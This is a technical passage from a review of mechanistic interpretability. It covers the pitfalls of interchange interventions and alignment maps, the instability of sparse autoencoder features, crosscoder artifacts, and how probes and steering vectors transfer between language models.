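The two sides have since moved closer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-authored the conference version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats the dispute as one about goals, since a direction can help predict and control the output without showing how the network normally produces it. *Parasite Features* (2026) extends the original worry by showing that linear alignment maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable. In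 one task, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Swaps that leave the natural range

The diagonal swap works by giving the second unit a value it never has on real texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows with a short proof that such off-distribution activations are hard to avoid. If the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r, then a source at c + (r, 0) and a base at c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives c + (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

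The same thing happens with almost any other shape. Every swap of coordinates stays inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the coordinates' individual values. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. If some combinations never occur naturally, enough swaps will produce one.

The study then measured this effect for three common methods:

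- adding the average difference between two conditions to the activations of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters;
- replacing activations of the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions;
- swapping the subspaces that Boundless DAS finds for the price-comparison task in Alpaca.

The study compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The study doesn't conclude that the methods are invalid, since whether a departure from natural activations matters depends on its direction and on what the researcher is claiming.

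A swap between different features can succeed if the change it makes to the activation doesn't affect the model's output. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the swap adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the change disappears. The change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the swap preserves that sign. But a change that cancels by the final output may still alter the layers in between, which would undermine a claim about those layers even though a claim about the output still holds.

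Other departures are pernicious, because they activate what the study calls hidden pathways. Its example has an activation with four coordinates, which feed three units:

u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network sets negative values to 0 and adds up the units. A positive total means class A. Each class has two kinds of input, and the intervention is meant to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

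| Input | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

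The network now assigns both B inputs to class A, so the intervention looks like a complete success. But it assigns the first one to A only because u₃ is active, and u₃ is 0 on every natural input. Moving the first input's activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), turns u₃ off again, and the total returns to 0.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only later. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, C. With the altered activation, the network answers A when this signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, the signal must reach at least 1 to produce C. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would miss this change, and no one can test every context in a language model.

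### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

The counterfactual latent loss, the target in distance and angle that Grant used for networks that allow no intervention, offers a partial remedy. If ĥ is the activation after a swap and h* is an average of natural activations that already have the values the swap should create, the training penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

Adding a small amount of this penalty to Boundless DAS on the Alpaca task brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

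*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also tested a version that applies only to the subspaces thought to carry the concept. On artificial data with ten classes, this version reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting maps worked better on classes held out of training. Across 30 training runs, the size of the departure during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on held-out classes.

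The penalty makes departures smaller but doesn't identify the dangerous ones, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples of the combination that the swap should produce. These were rare in the Alpaca data, so the researchers had to generate inputs that contained them. The swapped activation has no natural counterpart for comparison if the combination never occurs on natural inputs.

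### Maps that are too powerful

DAS searches only for rotations. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes a perfect score almost meaningless. Their theorem states that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map gives perfect agreement under interchange interventions. The assumptions are:

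1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Under the second assumption, each natural activation identifies the input that produced it. A swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and most such combinations correspond to no natural activation, so the map can send each of them to any activation. Under the third assumption, there is always an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the map can send the combination there. A stitch can turn clustered noise into correct classifications for the same reason.

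The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, testing the hypothesis that a model doing the two-name task first determines the order of the names. With randomly initialised weights, IIA reached 100% on models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that a model can do the task, because these models can't do it at all.

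An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of the largest model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The IIA from linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely. Similarly, in the hierarchical equality task from the previous section, nonlinear maps found the decisions about matching pairs almost perfectly in every layer, whereas linear maps did much worse in the third layer.

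The most useful reply is that a lookup table should not generalise to inputs it has never seen. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. But the 100% scores also came from held-out sentences, whose names had appeared in training, so new sentences alone were not a hard enough test.

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial result, but it assumes that the network encodes the concept linearly, so it can't test whether that is true. If a linear search fails, the concept may be absent or encoded nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that linear maps tracked the Pythia model's performance, but could not turn this into a formal argument for linearity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

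Some evidence supports the assumption of linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. *Parasite Features* reports that rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map, while combining a rotation with a more general linear map made spurious matches more likely. Because some linear maps are more restrictive than others, researchers should specify which ones their search allowed.

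### Several explanations can pass

Even a small search can find too many successful candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they imply different things about what the hidden units represent. The study tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with an IIA of 1, including several for each algorithm.

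Starting from the network's parts instead of an algorithm didn't narrow the results to a single explanation. The study found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

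These networks are tiny, and richer tasks may rule out more candidates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone, but no one can run the full search on a language model. The study also discusses the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control behaviour. That is reasonable for some purposes, but less so when someone claims to have found where a network represents a concept. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. Exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions isn't enough to establish where the network represents each variable.

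The choice of inputs can also let a wrong explanation pass a test. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a blog post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An explanation in which the wrong input affects the output passes a formal test for causal abstraction, because the test intervenes only on intermediate steps and never gives the inputs different values. The explanation fails once the inputs differ. A commenter suggested adding the condition that the inputs are equal. The author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good account of the mechanism.

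### Real features that look inert

The opposite error occurs when a network has more than one route to the same answer. Suppose two units both hold 1 on threatening texts and 0 on harmless ones, and the output is three times the larger value. Copying a 0 from a harmless text into one unit during a run on a threatening text leaves the output at 3 because the other unit is still 1, so the changed unit seems to do nothing. But copying a 1 from a threatening text into the same unit during a run on a harmless text raises the output from 0 to 3.

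Language models have backups of this kind. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that later components can become active when an earlier one is disabled. Swapping the earlier component may then have little effect even if the model normally depends on it.

A feature can also be spread over components that matter only together. Wu and colleagues found that the attention block at one layer of GPT-2 small was mainly responsible for adding the name-position information to the residual stream. Attention blocks consist of several heads, which move information between tokens. Each head in this block had an IIA of 0% by itself. The two most important heads together scored below 20%, whereas the block's full output reached about 48%. Testing one head at a time would have suggested that the layer doesn't carry the information.

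### Controls

No single check covers all of these errors, and some of the published examples passed checks that exposed others.

| Control | What it can expose | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the class of alignment maps before the search | A flexible map that does the computation itself | A linear combination of an unread feature and a dormant one |
| Repeat the search on an untrained model | Maps that succeed without any learned structure | A false match that depends on trained weights |
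| Test on held-out concepts | A map that has memorised particular names or facts | The MLP direction in GPT-2, which worked with new names and templates |
| Compare swapped activations with natural ones | Values or combinations that no input produces | A wrong explanation that relies only on natural activations |
| Swap in both directions | Inert features and some redundant ones | The diagonal in the three-unit toy network, which works both ways |

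The untrained baseline has to use the same class of maps, amount of training data and layer as the main experiment. Randomising a single component is also informative, as the MLP result shows. Held-out tests should change what a map could memorise, such as names, and separate properties that always occurred together in training.

For the distribution check, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a way to separate harmless departures from the natural distribution from harmful ones. The method projects the swapped activation onto the region occupied by its nearest natural neighbours, adds the remaining difference to many other natural activations, and checks whether any outputs change. If none do, the departure is probably harmless, although it could still change outputs in an untested context.

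"Both directions" has two meanings. Within one network, it means that each text should serve as both source and base, because redundancy can hide a feature in one of these roles. Between networks, it means running all four kinds of swap that Model Alignment Search uses, including those within each network. If a feature seems inert, researchers should also swap groups of components before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

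These controls reduce false matches but don't guarantee a unique explanation. Researchers can show the remaining uncertainty by testing rival algorithms and locations on the same swaps and reporting every one that passes.

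## How are individual features matched across models?

Researchers who claim that two models share a particular feature usually start with sparse autoencoders. They train a dictionary for each model, or one for both, and look for corresponding units. An interchange intervention needs a hypothesis about what the network computes, whereas a dictionary supplies thousands of candidate features without one. But most matches between dictionary units are based on correlation or geometry, and researchers have tested only a few by intervention.

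### From activations to dictionary units

For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder E turns the activation into a code z, which has one entry per dictionary unit. The function σ sets most entries to 0 and leaves none negative. The decoder D then rebuilds the activation from the few units that remain active. The vectors b and c are constant. Each unit therefore has two directions, an encoder vector (a row of E) that determines what activates it and a decoder vector (a column of D) that it adds to the reconstruction.

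Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

where R(z) is a penalty that keeps the code sparse. Many autoencoders use the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries of z. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the k largest entries for each token, and BatchTopK autoencoders apply a similar budget to a whole batch of tokens. In a typical setup, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, gave GPT-2 a dictionary of 16,384 units and allowed 64 of them to be active on each token.

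### Two ways to pair units

One way to match units is to run both models on the same text, record every unit's activity, and pair each unit with the one in the other dictionary whose activity correlates most strongly with its own. Li and colleagues did this with ordinary units in 2015. The method works for models of any width, but models that split text into different tokens need a common measure. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses only each unit's highest activity in a passage. Another weakness is that correlation doesn't measure what later layers do with a unit.

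The other way to match features is to compare their decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. This requires no text, but the axes must mean the same thing in both spaces. They do if both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, and roughly do for a model and its fine-tuned copy. Separately trained models need an alignment map first, because otherwise the decoder vectors for a shared concept could have a cosine near 0.

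The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7. Some studies require a one-to-one pairing, while others accept each unit's nearest neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the cosine, so two units with opposite decoder vectors count as a match even though they push the activation in opposite directions.

### One model, two dictionaries

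Matching should be easiest between two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same data but different random starting weights. If dictionary units were the model's own features, the two dictionaries should contain the same units.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries trained on the same data often contain different features. They found the best one-to-one pairing of units between dictionaries twice, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 units for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their units, while dictionaries of about 131,000 units for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35%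 of the units in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Larger dictionaries agreed less, and TopK autoencoders agreed less than those with an L1 penalty. Earlier researchers used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, which may explain why they reported more than 90% agreement for GPT-2.

Many of the unmatched units were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. The unit paired with it in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a full list of the features a model uses.

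Paulo and Belrose also found that all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same random seed. Earlier work had matched Gemma Scope units between adjacent layers, and they think that success probably depended on the shared seed.

When a unit fails to reappear, the second dictionary may lack that part of activation space, or it may have divided the same part differently. Suppose one dictionary has three units along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and another has units along

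(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The vectors in the second set are also perpendicular to each other and span the same subspace, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 2/3. So at a threshold of 0.7, the dictionaries have no units in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2's activations and measured how often each unit of one reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of units were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The unstable units spanned much the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions changed. In a test on artificial data, the researchers put 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but units for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

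Removing a random set of stable units from the reconstruction also harmed next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable units fire less often. Unstable units were more likely to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of the units was stable. Automatically written descriptions of the units could still score well, so checking stability is useful even when a unit has a plausible description.

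### The most important units can be the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception among the most important units. They ranked units by setting each one to 0 and measuring how much the language model's prediction error rose. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked units had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random.

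The cause was massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at particular tokens. In middle layers, they can make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct that direction in many ways. For example, if the first axis is the dominant direction, the autoencoder can produce (12, 0) with a single unit along (1, 0) with a value of 12. It can also use two units along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Another training run may learn a different pair.

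Setting one unit of the pair to 0 leaves (6, −8), which is wrong in both coordinates, so the unit looks essential. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-ranked unit's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage, which suggests that most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation. A large ablation effect therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit is a feature of the model.

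An L1 penalty discourages such pairs, because the penalty is 20 for the pair in the example and 12 for the single unit. Adding this kind of penalty to the TopK autoencoder raised agreement among GPT-2's top 50 units from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised agreement among the top 50 units, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Agreement across the whole dictionary still ranged from 44% to 68%, so massive activations don't explain most of the instability.

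These results make it hard to call any one unit "the" concept. A unit that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of training, but a unit that doesn't recur may still belong to a subspace that does. The results also provide a baseline for comparing models. If only 30% of the units in one model's dictionary have a counterpart in another's, the mismatch may not reflect a difference between the models, because two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B matched at no higher a rate.

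### One code for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids having to pair units afterwards. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with one shared code and a separate decoder for each model. For a base model and a version of it trained for chat, it computes

z = σ(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + b)

ĥ_base = D_base z + c_base

ĥ_chat = D_chat z + c_chat

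Unit j thus has one value on each token but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat. If the unit helps to rebuild both activations, both vectors should be long. If it helps with only one, the other should shrink towards zero. Researchers usually summarise this as

Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A value near 0 marks a unit as exclusive to the base model, one near 1 as exclusive to the chat model, and one near 0.5 as shared.

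Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stricter design. At each training step they choose one model at random, compute the code from that model's activation alone, and use it to rebuild the activations of every model. The loss is

Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − zᵢDⱼ‖

where Aⱼ holds model j's activations on a batch of inputs and zᵢ is the code from the chosen model i. A crosscoder unit can fire because of one model's activation, whereas a universal autoencoder has to find the unit from each model separately.

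One study matched units across three image models trained in different ways and found shared units for colours, curves, animal haunches and faces in crowds. The study compared how the models respond to a concept by generating an image for each model that strongly activated the shared unit. These images show what activates the unit in each model, but not how the model uses it.

### Shared units that look exclusive

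Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that decoder norms can be misleading. Earlier crosscoders used an L1 penalty equal to each unit's value multiplied by ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a concept present in both models look exclusive to the chat model.

In the first, complete shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weaker. Suppose that a unit's value is 1 whenever the concept appears, that the concept has size s in a model's activation, and that the penalty has a weight of 1. A decoder vector of length d then costs

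(s − d)² + d

The best length is s − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative. If s is 5 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, the best lengths are 4.5 and 0, so Δ is 1 even though both models contain the concept.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two units, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for the pair as for a single shared unit, so training doesn't favour the shared one. BatchTopK reduces both problems. It doesn't directly penalise long decoder vectors, and it limits how many units can be active, so a pair takes up two places where one would be enough.

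To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each unit labelled as exclusive to the chat model, they find the number β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β z d_chat − h_base‖²

over many tokens, and calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the unit is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Computing the ratio from the crosscoder's reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage, and computing it from the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

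On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 units as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these checks. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the units labelled as exclusive passed, and Δ also correlated with the two ratios, at 0.73 and 0.87.

They then tested the labels by intervention. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected units, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The closer the output was to the chat model's own, the more of the difference between the models those units accounted for. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 units with the highest Δ. Early in the response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top-ranked units did not outperform the bottom-ranked ones when ranked by Δ, but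 they did when ranked by latent scaling.

This is good evidence that the corrected method finds units that matter to the chat model. It doesn't cover the units labelled as shared, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. They also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire in different situations.

### When the models differ more, or hardly at all

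The meaning of a "shared" unit depends on which models the researcher compares. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to compare two small language models trained separately, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Many units had decoder vectors of similar length in both models, but the cosine between the two vectors was near 0, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. Chaudhari and colleagues took the low cosines as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

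That conclusion is too strong, because a shared concept could lie along unrelated directions in two separately trained models. But the result shows that similar norms are not evidence of similar directions. Some units in the improved crosscoder had a cosine near 1 because the design forces them to use the same decoder vector for both models.

Conversely, crosscoders can miss real differences after narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's behaviour through small, rare changes in its activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders miss these changes because they use their limited capacity on features the two models share. Finding no exclusive unit therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning changed nothing. Their modified crosscoder reserves some units for the difference between the two models' activations and trains them to predict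 it.

A shared code also makes it unclear which model made a unit fire. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* when comparing a student model before and after it learned from a teacher. They solved it by feeding activations from the same version of the student into both student inputs of the crosscoder while keeping the teacher's input fixed. Learning from the teacher changed firing rates by less than 20% for over 98% of frequently used units.

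Yu and colleagues then tested a related change by intervention. Students did better if they first trained on examples written by the teacher, and this extra training changed how they used existing features. Imposing the same change on a student that had skipped the extra training brought its accuracy close to that of a student that had done it. A shuffled version of the change did not help.

### Which matches have passed an intervention?

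Suppose two networks each have a unit that detects threatening texts, but only the first network uses its unit. A crosscoder can reconstruct both activations from one code unit with decoder vectors of equal length, so Δ is 0.5 and the code unit counts as shared. But increasing the code unit's activation changes the output of only the first network. A shared code unit is therefore evidence that the features occur together, and showing that they have the same effect requires an intervention in each model.

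An interchange intervention could supply that evidence. In each model m, the researcher would add

[zⱼ(source) − zⱼ(base)] dⱼ,ₘ

to the base activation and check that the output changes as the concept predicts. Published experiments cover parts of this test. Kassem and colleagues steer the fine-tuned model with a candidate unit's decoder vector, then try the same steering on the base model. If the base model responds too, the direction can control behaviour in both, even if the decoder norms mark the unit as exclusive. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a benchmark, still under review in 2026, that tests matches between dictionaries by ablating units and by substituting one for another.

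In Atlas-Alignment, Puri and colleagues compare a translated concept with one found directly in the target model. They start from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B whose units already have written labels. They run Gemma and the target model on the same 500,000 short texts and learn a map between the dictionary and the target model's activations. Their best map, orthogonal Procrustes, is restricted to rotations and reflections.

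To compare with native steering, they wrote texts on ten topics, such as gardening and video games. They computed a direction for each topic either inside the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B or in the Gemma dictionary, and translated the Gemma directions into Llama's space. The scores below show how much steering at the best strength raised the share of Llama's outputs that mention the topic, as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

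| Llama layer | Native direction | Translated by rotation | Translated by correlation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

Translation by rotation came within 5.6 points of native steering on average, while translation by correlation lost most of the effect. Correlation also did much worse at identifying individual units. When Puri and colleagues tried to recover 454 known Llama units from texts about their concepts, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct unit was 0.97 with rotation and 0.25 with correlation, where 1 means the correct unit always ranked first.

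This is strong evidence that directions for broad topics carry over between model families, but weaker evidence about individual units, since each steering direction combined many of them. Llama was also the only model steered, so the comparison doesn't show that the same directions control Gemma.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine stitches in both directions between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, with a penalty that encouraged each stitch to undo the other. To transfer a dictionary to the larger model, they converted the larger model's activations to the smaller model's space, applied the smaller model's autoencoder, and converted the result back. This is equivalent to a new autoencoder whose encoder and decoder vectors pass through different stitches. That difference also matters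 for probes and steering.

The transferred dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the larger model. One reason is that their vectors span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. Starting from a transferred dictionary still cut the computation needed to train a good one for a larger Pythia model by 30–50%. Probes transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million were about as accurate, on average over eight classification tasks, as probes trained on the larger model.

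Steering results were more uneven. Chen and colleagues computed directions to make Gemma 2 models answer in various European languages, then moved them between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. For some languages the transferred direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own, while for others it hardly worked at all. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better.

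They found a similar split among dictionary units carried from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. To separate structure from meaning, they had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A unit that fires on the last comma of a list would fire on both sentences, so it counts as structural, while a unit for food would fire only on the first and counts as semantic.

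For each unit, Chen and colleagues multiplied its activation by its direct contribution to the next token's score, then correlated the results before and after transfer. Structural units transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, but acknowledge that their measure of transfer is purely correlational.

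Chen and colleagues did intervene in both models for one structural feature. Attention heads often put much of their attention on the first token of a text when they have little to contribute, and some features push a head into this idle state. Removing one such feature's input to a later head in GPT-2 small reduced that head's attention to the first token, and removing the transferred feature had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 medium. But the transferred feature also had the opposite role in GPT-2 medium, activating attention, and Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this.

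## Does a direction that detects a concept in another model also control it there?

A linear map can usually transfer a probe from one language model to another with a modest loss of accuracy. Steering directions tend to lose more of their effect when transferred. Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept is rarely the one that best steers it. "The same feature" can therefore mean that we can detect a concept in the same way in two models, or that steering it has the same effect in both.

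### Two transfer rules

Suppose an invertible matrix M carries activations from model A to model B, so that h_B = Mh_A on every input. A steering direction d is a change to the activation. Adding it in model A gives h_A + d, which M carries to

M(h_A + d) = h_B + Md

The matching change in model B is therefore Md.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, wᵀh_A, and its counterpart in model B should give every input the same score. Since h_A = M⁻¹h_B,

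wᵀh_A = wᵀM⁻¹h_B = (M⁻ᵀw)ᵀh_B

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. The probe therefore becomes M⁻ᵀw.

For example, let M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering direction and (0.5, 2) as a probe. The cosine between these vectors is 2/4.25, or about 0.47, so they are about 62 degrees apart.

Using the wrong rule to convert a probe can change the sign of its score. The activation (−1, 5) in model A has a score of −1 + 5 = 4. In model B, this activation becomes (−2, 2.5). The correct probe, (0.5, 2), still gives 4, but the probe from the wrong rule, (2, 0.5), gives −2.75.

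The rules agree for every direction only if M is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, multiplied by a constant. If Md and M⁻ᵀd lie along the same line for every d, then MᵀMd is a multiple of d for every d, so MᵀM is a multiple of the identity matrix. For other maps, the rules can still agree on particular directions. In the example, one rule sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the other sends it to (0.5, 0), which points the same way.

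Real models often differ in width, so M has no inverse. Researchers can instead fit one affine map from A to B and another from B to A. To transfer a steering direction from A to B, they multiply it by the forward map's matrix. The map's constant term cancels because the direction is a difference between activations. To transfer a probe, they multiply it by the transpose of the backward map's matrix. Chen and colleagues used these rules for the stitches described in the previous section.

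### Steering vectors within a model family

Two 2025 studies transferred steering vectors between models of different sizes. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues proposed that an affine map connects the hidden states of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. Their explanation is that all such models use one universal set of features, and that each model's activation space is a different projection of it.

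To support this explanation, they tried to predict the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B from the dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and considered the remaining error of about 114 low. But if each of the 16,384 decoder vectors has length 1, as is usual, the whole dictionary has a size of √16,384 = 128. Predicting it from 3,584 unrelated columns would, by chance, remove about 22% of its squared size and leave an error of about 113. The result therefore doesn't show that the dictionaries are related.

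The steering results are better evidence. Bello and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each Gemma model from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, then transferred it to the other model. The transferred direction changed how harmless the receiving model's answers were about as much as that model's own direction did, although the researchers averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the receiving model's preferences under transferred vectors were highly correlated with its preferences under its own vectors. Some of that correlation would arise anyway, because the same model was answering the same questions.

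Their method follows the steering rule except that it maps a steering vector v to Av + p, keeping the constant term p, which should cancel. Even a steering vector of zero would therefore become a push along p. The error matters little if p is short compared with Av.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between models using the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens rather than hidden states. A model multiplies these vectors with its final hidden state to score each possible next token. The team used the map to transfer steering vectors between Llama 3 models and between GPT-2 models. In most cases, the transferred vectors had similar effects to the receiving model's own, on behaviours such as sycophancy in Llama 3 and toxicity in GPT-2.

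By the transfer rules, a map fitted on unembedding vectors should transfer probes, because unembedding vectors also turn activations into scores, but it shouldn't transfer steering vectors in general. Its success with steering vectors suggests that these models differ by something fairly close to a rotation, at least along the directions tested. Lee, Weber and colleagues also found that the cosine similarities between tokens were similar across most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, as they would be if the models differed by a rotation. The similarities matched much less closely across the Gemma 2 models.

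### Detecting and steering within one model

Before comparing models, we need to know whether the direction that best detects a concept in a single model also best controls it there. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Its main concepts were truthfulness, tested with true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, tested with Yelp reviews.

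The usual steering direction is the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For a probe, the spread within each group also matters. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each group is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Along the mean difference, the averages are 0.63 standard deviations apart. Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the groups, gives more weight to directions with little spread. In this example it is (1/9, 1), and the averages are 1.05 standard deviations apart along it.

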